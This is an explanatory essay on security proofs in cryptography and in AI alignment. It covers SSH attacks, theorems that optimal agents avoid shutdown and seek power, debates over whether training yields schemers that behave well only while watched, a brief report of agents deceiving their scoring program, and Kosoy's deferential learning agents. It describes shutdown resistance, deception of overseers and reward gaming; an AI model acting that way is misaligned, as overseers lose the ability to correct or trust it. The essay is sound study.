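Randomized encryption stops the eavesdropper from comparing ciphertexts, but another attack might still work. To rule out all efficient attacks, Goldwasser and Micali use a proof by reduction. They show how to turn any successful attacker into a program that solves a problem mathematicians believe is hard, in this case telling squares from non-squares without knowing the factors of n.

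For a single vote, a one-step reduction shows that an attacker who can read votes can also recognise squares. We give the attacker a number z and ask which vote it encrypts. If the attacker answers "no", z is probably a square, and if the answer is "yes", it probably isn't.

A longer message takes more work. Suppose an attacker answers "1" more often for encryptions of one l-bit message than for encryptions of another, and the two frequencies differ by ε (twice the advantage).

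1. Change the first message into the second one bit at a time. This takes at most l changes, so at least one of them must shift the attacker's frequency by ε/l or more.
2. Find such a change by encrypting the messages along the way many times and counting the attacker's answers.
3. To test an unknown number z, encrypt all the other bits in the ordinary way and put z in the position of the bit that changes.
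4. Use the attacker's answer to guess whether z is a square.

This program beats random guessing by at least ε/(5l). If no efficient program can recognise squares even that well, no efficient attacker can win the game. The reduction uses only the attacker's answers, so it also applies to attack methods that nobody has invented yet.

Goldwasser and Micali assumed without proof that recognising squares is hard, partly because mathematicians had worked on related problems in number theory for centuries without finding a fast method. Their proof replaces an open-ended question about how someone might read the votes with a narrow arithmetic question that people had studied for other reasons.

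The theorem also doesn't cover some stories about attackers. It assumes the attacker only listens, whereas a real one might alter messages. For example, anyone can multiply a ciphertext by 6 and keep the remainder after division by 77. If the ciphertext is 25, which encrypts a "no" vote, the product is 150 and the remainder is 73, which decrypts to "yes". The attacker still learns nothing about the vote, as the theorem guarantees, but has changed it.

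Cryptographers respond to such stories with stronger definitions. In a chosen-ciphertext game, the attacker can also submit its own ciphertexts and see how the receiver responds. Many systems add a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that only someone with a secret key can compute, so the receiver can detect changes.

### SSH and the missing length field

Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to remote computers. It divides data into packets, and each packet starts with a field giving its length. SSH encrypts this field along with the data, which makes it harder for an eavesdropper to see where packets begin.

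In 2002 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described a weakness in SSH's encryption. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre studied the problem formally in *Authenticated encryption in SSH* (2002) and showed that an attacker with enough control over the network could tell which of two chosen messages SSH had encrypted. They then proposed several small modifications and proved the modified versions secure in a chosen-ciphertext game.

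In 2009, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, recovered parts of encrypted messages, and their method also applied to one of the versions with a proof. The attack exploits a common way of encrypting long messages called CBC mode. The sender cuts the message into blocks and combines each with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. The receiver reverses this:

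pᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ D(cᵢ)

Here pᵢ is a block of the message, cᵢ is its ciphertext, D decrypts a single block, and ⊕ compares two strings of bits, giving 1 wherever they differ. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker copies a ciphertext block c from the connection and wants to know the message block p behind it.
2. When the connection is quiet, the attacker sends c again as the start of a new packet.
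3. The receiver decrypts c, obtains some block p′, and reads its first 32 bits as the packet's length. It must wait for that much data before it can check the MAC.
4. The attacker sends random blocks one at a time until the receiver reports a MAC error. The amount of data sent reveals the length, and so the first 32 bits of p′.
5. Both p and p′ contain D(c), so they differ only through the ciphertext blocks that came before c on each occasion. The attacker saw both of those blocks and can calculate the first 32 bits of p.

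In this simple form the attack always succeeds, but it needs about 2²⁷ (134 million) blocks on average. OpenSSH, then the most widely used implementation, rejects packets whose stated length is too large or does not fit a whole number of blocks, which usually ends the connection early. Against OpenSSH with the usual 128-bit blocks, Albrecht and colleagues could recover 14 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁴ (1 in 16,384) and 32 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁸ (1 in 262,144).

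Random guessing would also get 14 bits right once in 16,384 tries, but this attacker knows when the attack has succeeded. For 32 bits, the attack is 16,384 times more likely to succeed than a guess. Each failure ends the connection, so the danger is greatest when a program reconnects automatically and sends the same password every time. An attacker who chooses the right moments could then recover 32 bits within 16,400 connections. Albrecht and colleagues tested the attacks on an unmodified server and recovered 14 bits several times, but never saw the 32-bit attack succeed in the time they had.

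The variants that Bellare and colleagues had studied fared differently:

| Variant | Security proof in 2002 | Vulnerable to the 2009 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SSH in CBC mode | No | Yes |
| SSH-NPC: a random starting block for each packet, fixed padding | No | Yes |
| SSH-$NPC: a random starting block for each packet, random padding | Yes | Yes, if built in the natural way |
| SSH-CTR: counter mode, which replaces CBC | Yes | No |
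| SSH-CTRIV-CBC: the starting block is an encrypted counter | Yes | No |
| SSH-EIV-CBC: the starting block is an encryption of the last ciphertext block | Yes | No |

An attacker could win the two-message game against SSH-$NPC every time. The attacker picks two messages that differ in one block, which starts with the number 0 in one message and 32 in the other. After receiving the ciphertext, the attacker replays that block as the start of a new packet. The receiver disconnects at once if it reads a length of 0 but waits for more data if it reads 32, so the attacker can tell which message was encrypted.

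The 2002 theorem ruled out this kind of success, but only within its model, where the receiver gets each ciphertext whole and gives the same error whatever has gone wrong. The model has no length field. A real SSH receiver gets data in pieces, and the decrypted length determines how long it waits. Bellare and colleagues recognised that decryption could fail in several ways, but their model did not let the attacker tell those failures apart.

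Some obvious repairs would have failed. Removing OpenSSH's length checks would have raised the attack's success rate to 100%. Computing the MAC from the ciphertext instead of the message would also have left SSH vulnerable, even though that general construction has its own proof of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks.

### Repairing the model

Counter mode stopped the attack, and *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Encryption Modes* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2006) had standardized its use three years earlier. However, the 2002 proof did not establish that counter mode was safe from such attacks, because its model could not represent them.

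Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, extended the model to let the attacker deliver a ciphertext in fragments, which the receiver stores until it has enough to continue. They proved that SSH in counter mode is secure in this setting, given reasonable assumptions about the underlying cipher and MAC. This resembles the counterexample-guided loop, except that the counterexample changed which situations the proof had to cover, and one of the existing designs was proved secure in the extended model.

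OpenSSH's developers had changed their software to block the 2009 attack on CBC mode. In 2016, *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, by Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, described an attack that got around this change by measuring how long the receiver spent computing the MAC instead of counting bytes. The researchers also scanned the internet in late 2015 and found about 17 million SSH servers. Roughly a million were still vulnerable to the 2009 attack or a variant of it, and another 20,000 were vulnerable to the new one.

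Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues then proved three newer encryption modes secure in a corrected version of a later model that also covers fragments. These modes still do not stop an active attacker from finding packet boundaries or disrupting the service. The proofs do not cover those harms because they concern only the secrecy and integrity of messages.

### The dispute over provable security

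The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had doubted the value of such proofs before anyone broke a proven version of SSH. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style often has limited relevance to real security and leads to misleading papers. One of their examples is OAEP, a method for preparing messages for RSA encryption. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it with a security argument in 1994, and Victor Shoup found a gap in that argument in 2001.

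Koblitz and Menezes also objected that many reductions are loose, meaning that they turn a fast attacker into a very slow solver. In Goldwasser and Micali's reduction, for example, the solver beats guessing by as little as 1 in 50,000 for a 1,000-bit message and a gap of 10%. To make its answer reliable, it must repeat the test on about 50,000², or 2.5 billion, fresh numbers of the same type. The proof therefore excludes only attackers that are billions of times faster than the best method of recognising squares. This is still a strong guarantee if the key is long enough, but it may be weak for shorter keys.

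The computer scientist Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that the criticism was misleading and reflected ignorance of the field's basic notions.

The history of SSH partly supports Koblitz and Menezes, because a reader who took "provably secure" at face value could have adopted SSH-$NPC and been no safer. But it also supports the defenders of security proofs, because three of the four versions with proofs resisted the attack, and the original proof was explicit enough for Paterson and Watson to identify what it had left out and add it. Albrecht, Paterson and Watson saw great value in security proofs, but asked how anyone could know that a proposed change really fixes SSH.

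### Wei Dai and Paul Christiano on the precedent

The history of cryptography made Dai, who had found the 2002 weakness in SSH, much more pessimistic about AI alignment. Dai asked Christiano why it had not affected him in the same way, and what he would do if researchers could not be confident that their definitions, assumptions and proofs were correct.

Christiano replied that he might become more pessimistic if he studied cases where careful analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, though, theorists can usually describe attacks that a security model omits, and real systems remain vulnerable mainly because people give security low priority. He expected that a theorist like him who was not a security specialist could quickly describe such attacks for almost any working system with a proof. He suggested SSH as a test and guessed that experts would already know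 of a material weakness in its model.

The 2016 timing attack fits Christiano's view. Albrecht, Paterson and Watson had warned in 2009 that identical error messages might not be enough, because the stages of decryption take different amounts of time. The million servers still vulnerable to the 2009 attack also suggest neglect more than ignorance.

The 2009 attack itself fits Dai's view better. It came seven years after the proof, when most people considered SSH secure. According to Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, no model of this type of encryption had until then accounted for ciphertexts arriving in fragments. Experts may find it easy to list things a model ignores, such as timing or power consumption, and still miss the omission that matters.

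Christiano was also unsure whether alignment resembles security analysis, because cryptographers have to assume that attackers exist, while alignment researchers are trying to avoid creating one. A gap in a proof may do no harm if training never produces a system that works against its overseers, because nothing would be searching for the gap. But such a system could look for gaps as deliberately as the people who attacked SSH, which would make Dai's comparison much more worrying.

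Alignment stories are also harder to make precise than a computer scientist's hard cases, such as a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. Christiano thinks this is usually a difference of degree, since theorists rarely need to write out the whole graph either.

Before anyone used an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, Christiano would want proofs of the key properties that can be proved, and demonstrations of how the system could fail if an important claim were false. He would also want engineers to make the training procedure as bad as the safety argument's assumptions allow, then test the result extensively.

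## Power-seeking: turning a failure story into a theorem

In Christiano's failure stories, AIs repeatedly follow plans that gain them influence, which they then use against their overseers. Many alignment researchers expect such plans from almost any capable agent, whatever its goal. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

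Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 made this into a general claim, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals help with a very wide range of final goals, so agents that want quite different things are likely to pursue them. Survival and resources are the usual candidates. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds a failure story on this claim:

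1. People build agents that plan strategically and are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Some of these agents have objectives that their designers did not intend.
3. Power helps with almost any objective, so the agents try to gain it and keep it, even when people try to stop them.
4. If the agents are capable enough, humanity permanently loses control.

Cryptographers wrote definitions to rule out their failure stories. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead tried to prove part of the AI failure story, the claim in step 3 that power helps with most objectives. Skeptics had suggested that people believe that claim only because they imagine AI systems as human.

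### The robot and its off switch

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0 the agent considers only the next state, and near 1 it values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. An optimal policy collects the most reward after discounting.

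Suppose the cleaning robot has finished its shift. It can switch itself off for good, or it can go into the hallway and from there settle permanently in either the kitchen or the lobby. Only the place where it ends up matters. Give the three end states the rewards 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order:

| Off | Kitchen | Lobby | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
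| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six. If we draw the three rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best for two thirds of reward functions. With 99 rooms instead of two, the share would be 99%.

The general proof uses swaps. If a reward function makes "off" the best state, exchanging the rewards of "off" and the kitchen produces a function that favors staying on. Different starting functions give different results, so at least as many functions favor staying on as favor switching off. Swapping "off" with the lobby instead gives a second set that doesn't overlap with the first, so the ratio here is two to one.

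Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, they average over reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the highest total discounted reward any policy can collect from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it starts, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hallway has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. This 2/3 is an amount of reward, whereas the earlier two thirds was a share of reward functions. If rewards were uniform between 0 and 10 instead, the two powers would be 5 and about 6.7, but the share would not change.

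### What "most reward functions" means

The theorem does not require independent rewards. A reward function's orbit is the set of all functions made by reassigning its rewards to the states, as in the table. "Most reward functions favor X over Y" means that in every orbit, at least as many members favor X as favor Y.

Turner and colleagues proved that an action tends to be optimal in this sense when the futures it leaves open include a relabeled copy of those another action leaves open. To hold at every discount rate, this result needs a rather exact symmetry between the two sets of futures, but a looser symmetry is enough for agents that maximize long-run average reward. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever. Shutdown is often such a state, and the agent can never leave it, so policies that are optimal for average reward tend to avoid it.

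The same mathematics can favour good behaviour. It suggests that the robot will tend not to break a vase straight away, since a broken vase closes off options. The tendency to seek power also has exceptions, because power is an average over reward functions, while "most" is a count of them. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

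They also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. The theorem covers a single agent that acts optimally in a finite world it can observe completely.

### Beyond optimal policies

Trained systems are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. Consider any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and chooses between outcomes in sets A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a fixed rearrangement of θ turns every setting that favors A into one that favors B. If n rearrangements do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A.

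The procedure doesn't need to be intelligent. For example, a robot with a dial numbered 1 to 6 might switch itself off at 1 and stay on at every other number. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes its choice, so the ratio is five to one. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot that always switches itself off, because that robot is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. A learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the rewards they consider, so switching between those rewards can't send it elsewhere. A better algorithm might be able to fetch either the key in the first room or a sword in a distant one. If it stays for the key, swapping the values of the key and the sword makes it leave. They speculate that more capable training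 methods are generally more retargetable, and that trained agents will eventually tend to seek power in the real world.

They also list cases where the result is not worrying or does not apply. The AI might share human interests, or its decisions might not be retargetable. Its decisions might also be retargetable only over immediate actions, such as pressing "left" or "jump", and not over final outcomes.

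### From a count to a prediction

Counting reward functions doesn't measure how often training produces each one. Suppose a company's training method gives "off" the highest reward in 99 robots out of 100. Staying on still has the highest reward in four of the six rows in the table, but in only one robot out of 100. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice.

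The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this gap defeats the argument. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws an analogy with a man who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of swaps that lead to crime without making him any more dangerous.

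Whether a swapped goal is a near miss depends on whether training ever distinguishes between the two goals. The man learned his values in a society where people constantly distinguish helping from robbing. If a robot never encounters its off switch in training, two goals that differ only in how they rank shutdown fit the training data equally well. Thorstad's objection therefore shows that the theorem needs a premise about training, but leaves open whether that premise is true.

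His second objection replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent counts sheep forever. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the robot's alternatives are still the kitchen and the lobby, then 1,000 of the 1,002 independent draws favor Dreamland, so we should expect the robot to go there. If that prediction is right, we can easily make AI harmless by giving it a Dreamland to enter. But if we reject the prediction because the sheep-counting states are all really alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too.

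Thorstad also distinguishes the theorem from the failure story it is supposed to support. The story requires agents that pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, but an agent can seek power in the theorem's sense to save the whales. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values.

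As evidence that AI systems also have competing values, Thorstad told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is better evidence of what a model understands than of what it will do. GPT-4o also belongs to a much less capable generation than the OpenAI agents that deceived their scoring program in July 2026.

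In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its desires, and towards keeping options open, but not towards most of the goals on Bostrom's list. Disempowering people might even close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. One critic objected that Gallow's models contain no action like gathering resources for later use. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

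In 2024 Turner wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving his own theorems, and he described both papers as irrelevant counting arguments. His main reason is that "reward" is a misleading word. In modern reinforcement learning, the reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and the trained network need not pursue reward. A theorem about policies that maximize reward may therefore not describe any system that engineers build. He still thinks the results could be informative about systems that plan towards goals they represent internally, and he considers the paper on retargetability more applicable to real training.

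### Tarsney's four kinds of power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) answers Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney drops the assumption that agents add up discounted rewards. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome, and each strategy gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

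The proofs are about a "random agent", which maximizes the expected value of a randomly drawn utility function. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, give every range of utility functions some chance, and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

| Kind of power | Position A beats position B when | A random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and some others | is likelier to choose A |
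| Interiority | A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | almost surely chooses A |
| Permuted inclusion | A beats B by inclusion after someone relabels the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | A beats B by interiority after someone relabels the outcomes | is likelier to choose A |

The argument about the off switch is stronger if the robot can still switch itself off after entering the hallway. Staying on then includes everything that switching off offers, so no reward function strictly favors switching off at once. With independent rewards, two thirds of reward functions strictly favor staying on and one third are indifferent. If the robot tosses a coin when indifferent, it stays on with probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.

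Dreamland doesn't affect this argument, because Dreamland and the two rooms lead to different outcomes and neither range of lotteries includes the other. The two permuted kinds of power do rely on relabeling, so they remain open to Thorstad's objection. However, inclusion rarely applies, since most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others.

Tarsney also proved that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will do. With three outcomes, the proof compares two positions:

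- In the first, the agent can eliminate one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each.
- In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

An agent that is happy with every outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 4/5 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/2 in the first and 3/5 in the second. Which position a random agent prefers depends on whether such agents are usually easy or hard to please, and we cannot infer that from our ignorance of their goals.

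The prediction is firmer when an agent could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent would want this unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. The theory predicts much less in a world where many powerful agents keep each other in check. One agent's power also need not reduce anyone else's. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any topping another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

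Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems have anything like random goals. The results support one premise of Carlsmith's story and do not affect the others.

### The dispute over counting schemers

The gap between counting and predicting also led to a second dispute, this one about scheming. An AI schemes when it behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Carlsmith had argued that a very wide range of goals would lead an AI to scheme, whereas an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. On this argument, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

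Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody of Carlsmith's reasoning. Suppose engineers train a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers using 992 examples. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit all 992, and the share of these that also get at least half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to compute. By Carlsmith's reasoning, the network should fail on new sums, but real networks generalize. Networks that fail to generalize exist, often close to the ones that training finds, so training must strongly favor some functions over others.

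Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favor any. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They also reject Carlsmith's "hazy" version of the argument, which claims only that scheming deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer. They argue that people could once have said the same about networks that fail to generalize.

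In comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes reply that it should instead count the programs or network settings that produce each function, and that simple functions have more of them. If a program has 10 bits and a simple rule uses only 3, the other 7 can take any value, so 128 programs produce that rule, while only one produces a rule that needs all 10 bits. This count predicts that networks generalize. Byrnes argues that it still favors schemers, because "pursue some goal or other" is a shorter description than "be helpful", and a capable schemer with any goal would give the right answers in training. He concedes that deception takes extra computation, which weighs against it, and that the argument has little force for systems that can't scheme.

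Another commenter pointed to a video game agent whose trainers wanted it to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to run to the right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the data. This is encouraging when trainers know which two goals they need to separate and can build a situation that does so, but a schemer behaves well in every situation it recognises as a test.

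Turner replied to Hubinger that nobody knows what share of network settings would produce a schemer. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses a geometry puzzle to explain why this matters. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and we draw a chord of the circle at random. The probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's side is 1/3 if we pick its endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. The probability depends on how we choose the chord, just as the probability of getting a schemer depends on how training selects a network.

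A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of drawing a mind at random. The post's author replied that legs would also be rare among all possible creatures at least as intelligent as a mouse, yet evolution regularly produces them. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from real training. That seems right, since the parody refutes a uniform count over functions but does not establish a figure as low as 0.1%. A network's good performance on new sums is little evidence of what it would do if it could gain from deceiving its trainers.

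### What a designer can take from the theorem

A guarantee lists conditions that a design must satisfy. The power-seeking theorems list conditions under which most goals lead to trouble, so a designer can use them in reverse. If a design meets every condition, its safety depends on training it to have one of the minority of goals that favor accepting shutdown. Otherwise the designer has to break a condition:

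| Condition | A design that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Shutdown permanently ends the agent's other options | Operators pause the agent and later let it resume |
| The agent gives great weight to the distant future | The agent considers only its next step |
| The agent ranks only final outcomes | The agent has a strong aversion to resisting people |
| A change of goal can change the response to the off switch | The agent accepts shutdown whatever its task |

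If one of the theorems' conditions does not hold, this argument for expecting power-seeking no longer applies, but that does not prove the agent is safe. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the agent might still seek power for another reason, such as because it was rewarded for doing so in training.

Some of these changes would also make an agent less competitive. For example, an agent that considers only its next step would plan poorly. The change in the last row requires less but is still difficult. Customers want a retargetable AI, meaning one they can direct to almost any task, and its response to the off switch has to stay the same across all those tasks. Some researchers hope to prove such obedience directly from a mathematical model of the world.

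## Irreversible mistakes: Vanessa Kosoy's bounds for agents that defer to a human

Vanessa Kosoy is one of these researchers. She wants to state mathematically how an AI should treat the person it works for, and then prove that a learning algorithm behaves that way. Learning is itself an obstacle, because an agent that learns by trial and error finds out what an action does by taking it, and some actions are irreversible. The cleaning robot can illustrate the failure story:

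1. The robot earns reward for clean floors, and it tries every product on its trolley to find out which works best.
2. One bottle holds a solvent that eats through wiring.
3. The robot tries the solvent, ruins its own motors and never cleans again.

Kosoy calls a state like this a trap. For a very capable AI, the worst traps would be states in which people have died or have permanently lost control.

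### Two offices and two bottles

Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it earns than the best possible agent would. They look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than time. Suppose the best possible agent earns a reward of 1 a day and a learner's regret after T days is at most √T. The learner then loses at most 100 in its first 10,000 days, or 1% of what the best agent earns, and at most 1,000 in its first million days, or 0.1%.

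Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to time, whatever the agent does afterward. Two mirror-image environments are enough to prove that no algorithm can keep regret low in both. For the robot, these could be two offices, each with an unlabeled red bottle and an unlabeled blue one. In the north office, the red bottle holds floor cleaner and the blue one holds solvent. In the south office, the contents are swapped. A working robot earns 1 a day, and a ruined one earns 0.

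The robot doesn't know which office it is in. Let p be the probability that the first bottle it uses is red. Its expected regret over T days is then:

- north office: at least (1 − p)T
- south office: at least pT

These add up to T, so in at least one office the robot loses at least half of what it could have earned, however long it runs. Using neither bottle doesn't help, since a robot that never cleans earns nothing. Everitt and colleagues also built their impossibility proof from two worlds, but their agent never finds out which one it is in, while this robot finds out as soon as it opens the wrong bottle, too late to use the information.

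Most researchers who prove regret bounds avoid the problem in one of two ways. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or stop counting the continuing losses from earlier mistakes. Under the second approach, an agent can wreck itself and still have low regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. If an agent picks one of ten actions at random 1% of the time, it has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a fatal action on each visit to a state where one of the ten is fatal. After 5,000 visits, the chance that it has taken that action is above 99%.

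That may be acceptable in a video game, but not in a spacecraft or an operating theatre, unless engineers have a simulation good enough to make all the fatal mistakes in. Traps are also more common than the bottles suggest. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview of her research programme, notes that the problem is especially serious when an agent deals with other agents, because they have memories. For example, a robot whose owner catches it lying can't return to the state in which it had never been caught.

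### Handing control to a human

An agent can avoid traps only if it starts with some knowledge of where they are. People who can do a task already have this knowledge, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent gets this knowledge by watching a human advisor. On each round, the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to the advisor. When it delegates, it sees what the advisor did and what happened.

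Kosoy makes two assumptions about the advisor, and calls an advisor who meets them "sane":

- The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value.
- In every state, the advisor has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

The advisor can therefore be quite bad at the job. If no action in an environment is dangerous, even an advisor who picks actions at random is sane for a small enough ε. An agent that delegates forever has no useful regret bound, because it may only match the advisor's mediocre performance.

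The agent begins with a finite list of N hypotheses. Each one combines a guess about how the environment works with a guess about how the advisor behaves. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random, giving more weight to those that fit the evidence, and plan as if it were true for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each planned action, check all the hypotheses still on the list. If the advisor might take that action under every one of them, take it. If even one implies that the advisor never would, delegate.
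3. Update the probabilities after each round, and delete any hypothesis that falls below a threshold.

In the office, the robot has two hypotheses. Either it is in the north office, where the advisor uses only the red bottle, or it is in the south office, where the advisor uses only the blue one. Neither bottle passes the check, so the robot delegates. When the advisor picks up the red bottle, the robot eliminates the south office hypothesis and never needs to delegate again.

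The regret bound depends on the horizon h = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. The horizon is roughly the number of rounds the agent cares about. Kosoy proved that total regret grows no faster than h^(3/4) and that the number of times the agent delegates to the human grows like h^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on total regret becomes 1,000 times larger, so the bound on average regret per round falls to a tenth. The total number of delegations becomes only about ten times larger.

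Under the theorem, the agent can still fall into a trap. It might delete the true hypothesis after a run of misleading evidence and then take an action that only that hypothesis marked as dangerous. The regret bound accounts for this risk, because an agent that falls into a trap early loses nearly all the reward.

The bound is also very loose when there are many hypotheses. The loss per round is at most a constant times

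(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) / h)^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions and t measures how costly recoverable mistakes are. Take ten hypotheses, ten actions, an advisor with ε = 0.1 and recoverable mistakes that cost next to nothing. If the unspecified constant is 1, keeping the loss below 1% requires a horizon of about 5 quadrillion rounds. At one action a second, that is roughly 150 million years. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, but a realistic agent would also need far more than ten hypotheses. Kosoy's theorem covers only finite lists of hypotheses, states and actions, and engineers have to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon in advance.

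*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a similar handover, but with a cost budget instead of a check on individual actions. Before acting, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred to the highest cost that a trusted fallback policy could plausibly incur from there. If the budget is 10 and the agent has used 6, it may go ahead when the fallback policy would add at most 3. If the fallback policy might add 5, it takes over for good. The expected total stays within the budget because the agent never takes a step after which the fallback policy might exceed it.

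Kosoy's assumption that the advisor never enters a trap is the weakest part of the theorem when the advisor is a real person. Suppose a tired cleaner reaches for the solvent once in a million times. The agent checks only whether the advisor might take an action, so it is now free to use the solvent every day. A better rule would account for how rarely the advisor takes an action.

### Quantilizers

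Jessica Taylor had already proposed such a rule at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market. If its only goal is to make money, the plan with the highest score might cause a crash. Taylor's alternative, called a quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution over plans, such as the probability that a human trader would choose each one. It ranks these plans by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, with plans weighted by the trusted distribution. With q = 1, it imitates the trader. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that considers only plans the trader might choose.

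The safety bound takes one line to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be a harm that the score leaves out, which can be zero but not negative. The quantilizer chooses a plan in the top fraction with probability D(a)/q and never chooses any other. Its expected harm is therefore

Σ (D(a)/q) · c(a), summed over the top plans

≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a), summed over all plans.

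The last sum is the expected harm of following the trusted distribution, so quantilizing multiplies expected harm by at most 1/q. The designers don't need to know what the harm is, as long as they believe that the trader rarely causes it. If the trader's plans carry a 1% risk of a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 has a risk of at most 5%. With q = 0.01, the limit is 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

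No other way of choosing gets a higher expected score under the same limit. In the worst case, all the harm comes from one plan, and an agent that chooses it k times as often as the trader does causes k times the expected harm. A maximizer that always picks a plan the trader would choose once in a million times can therefore cause a million times the expected harm. A quantilizer chooses only among the highest-scoring plans and multiplies the trader's probability of choosing each by the same factor, 1/q.

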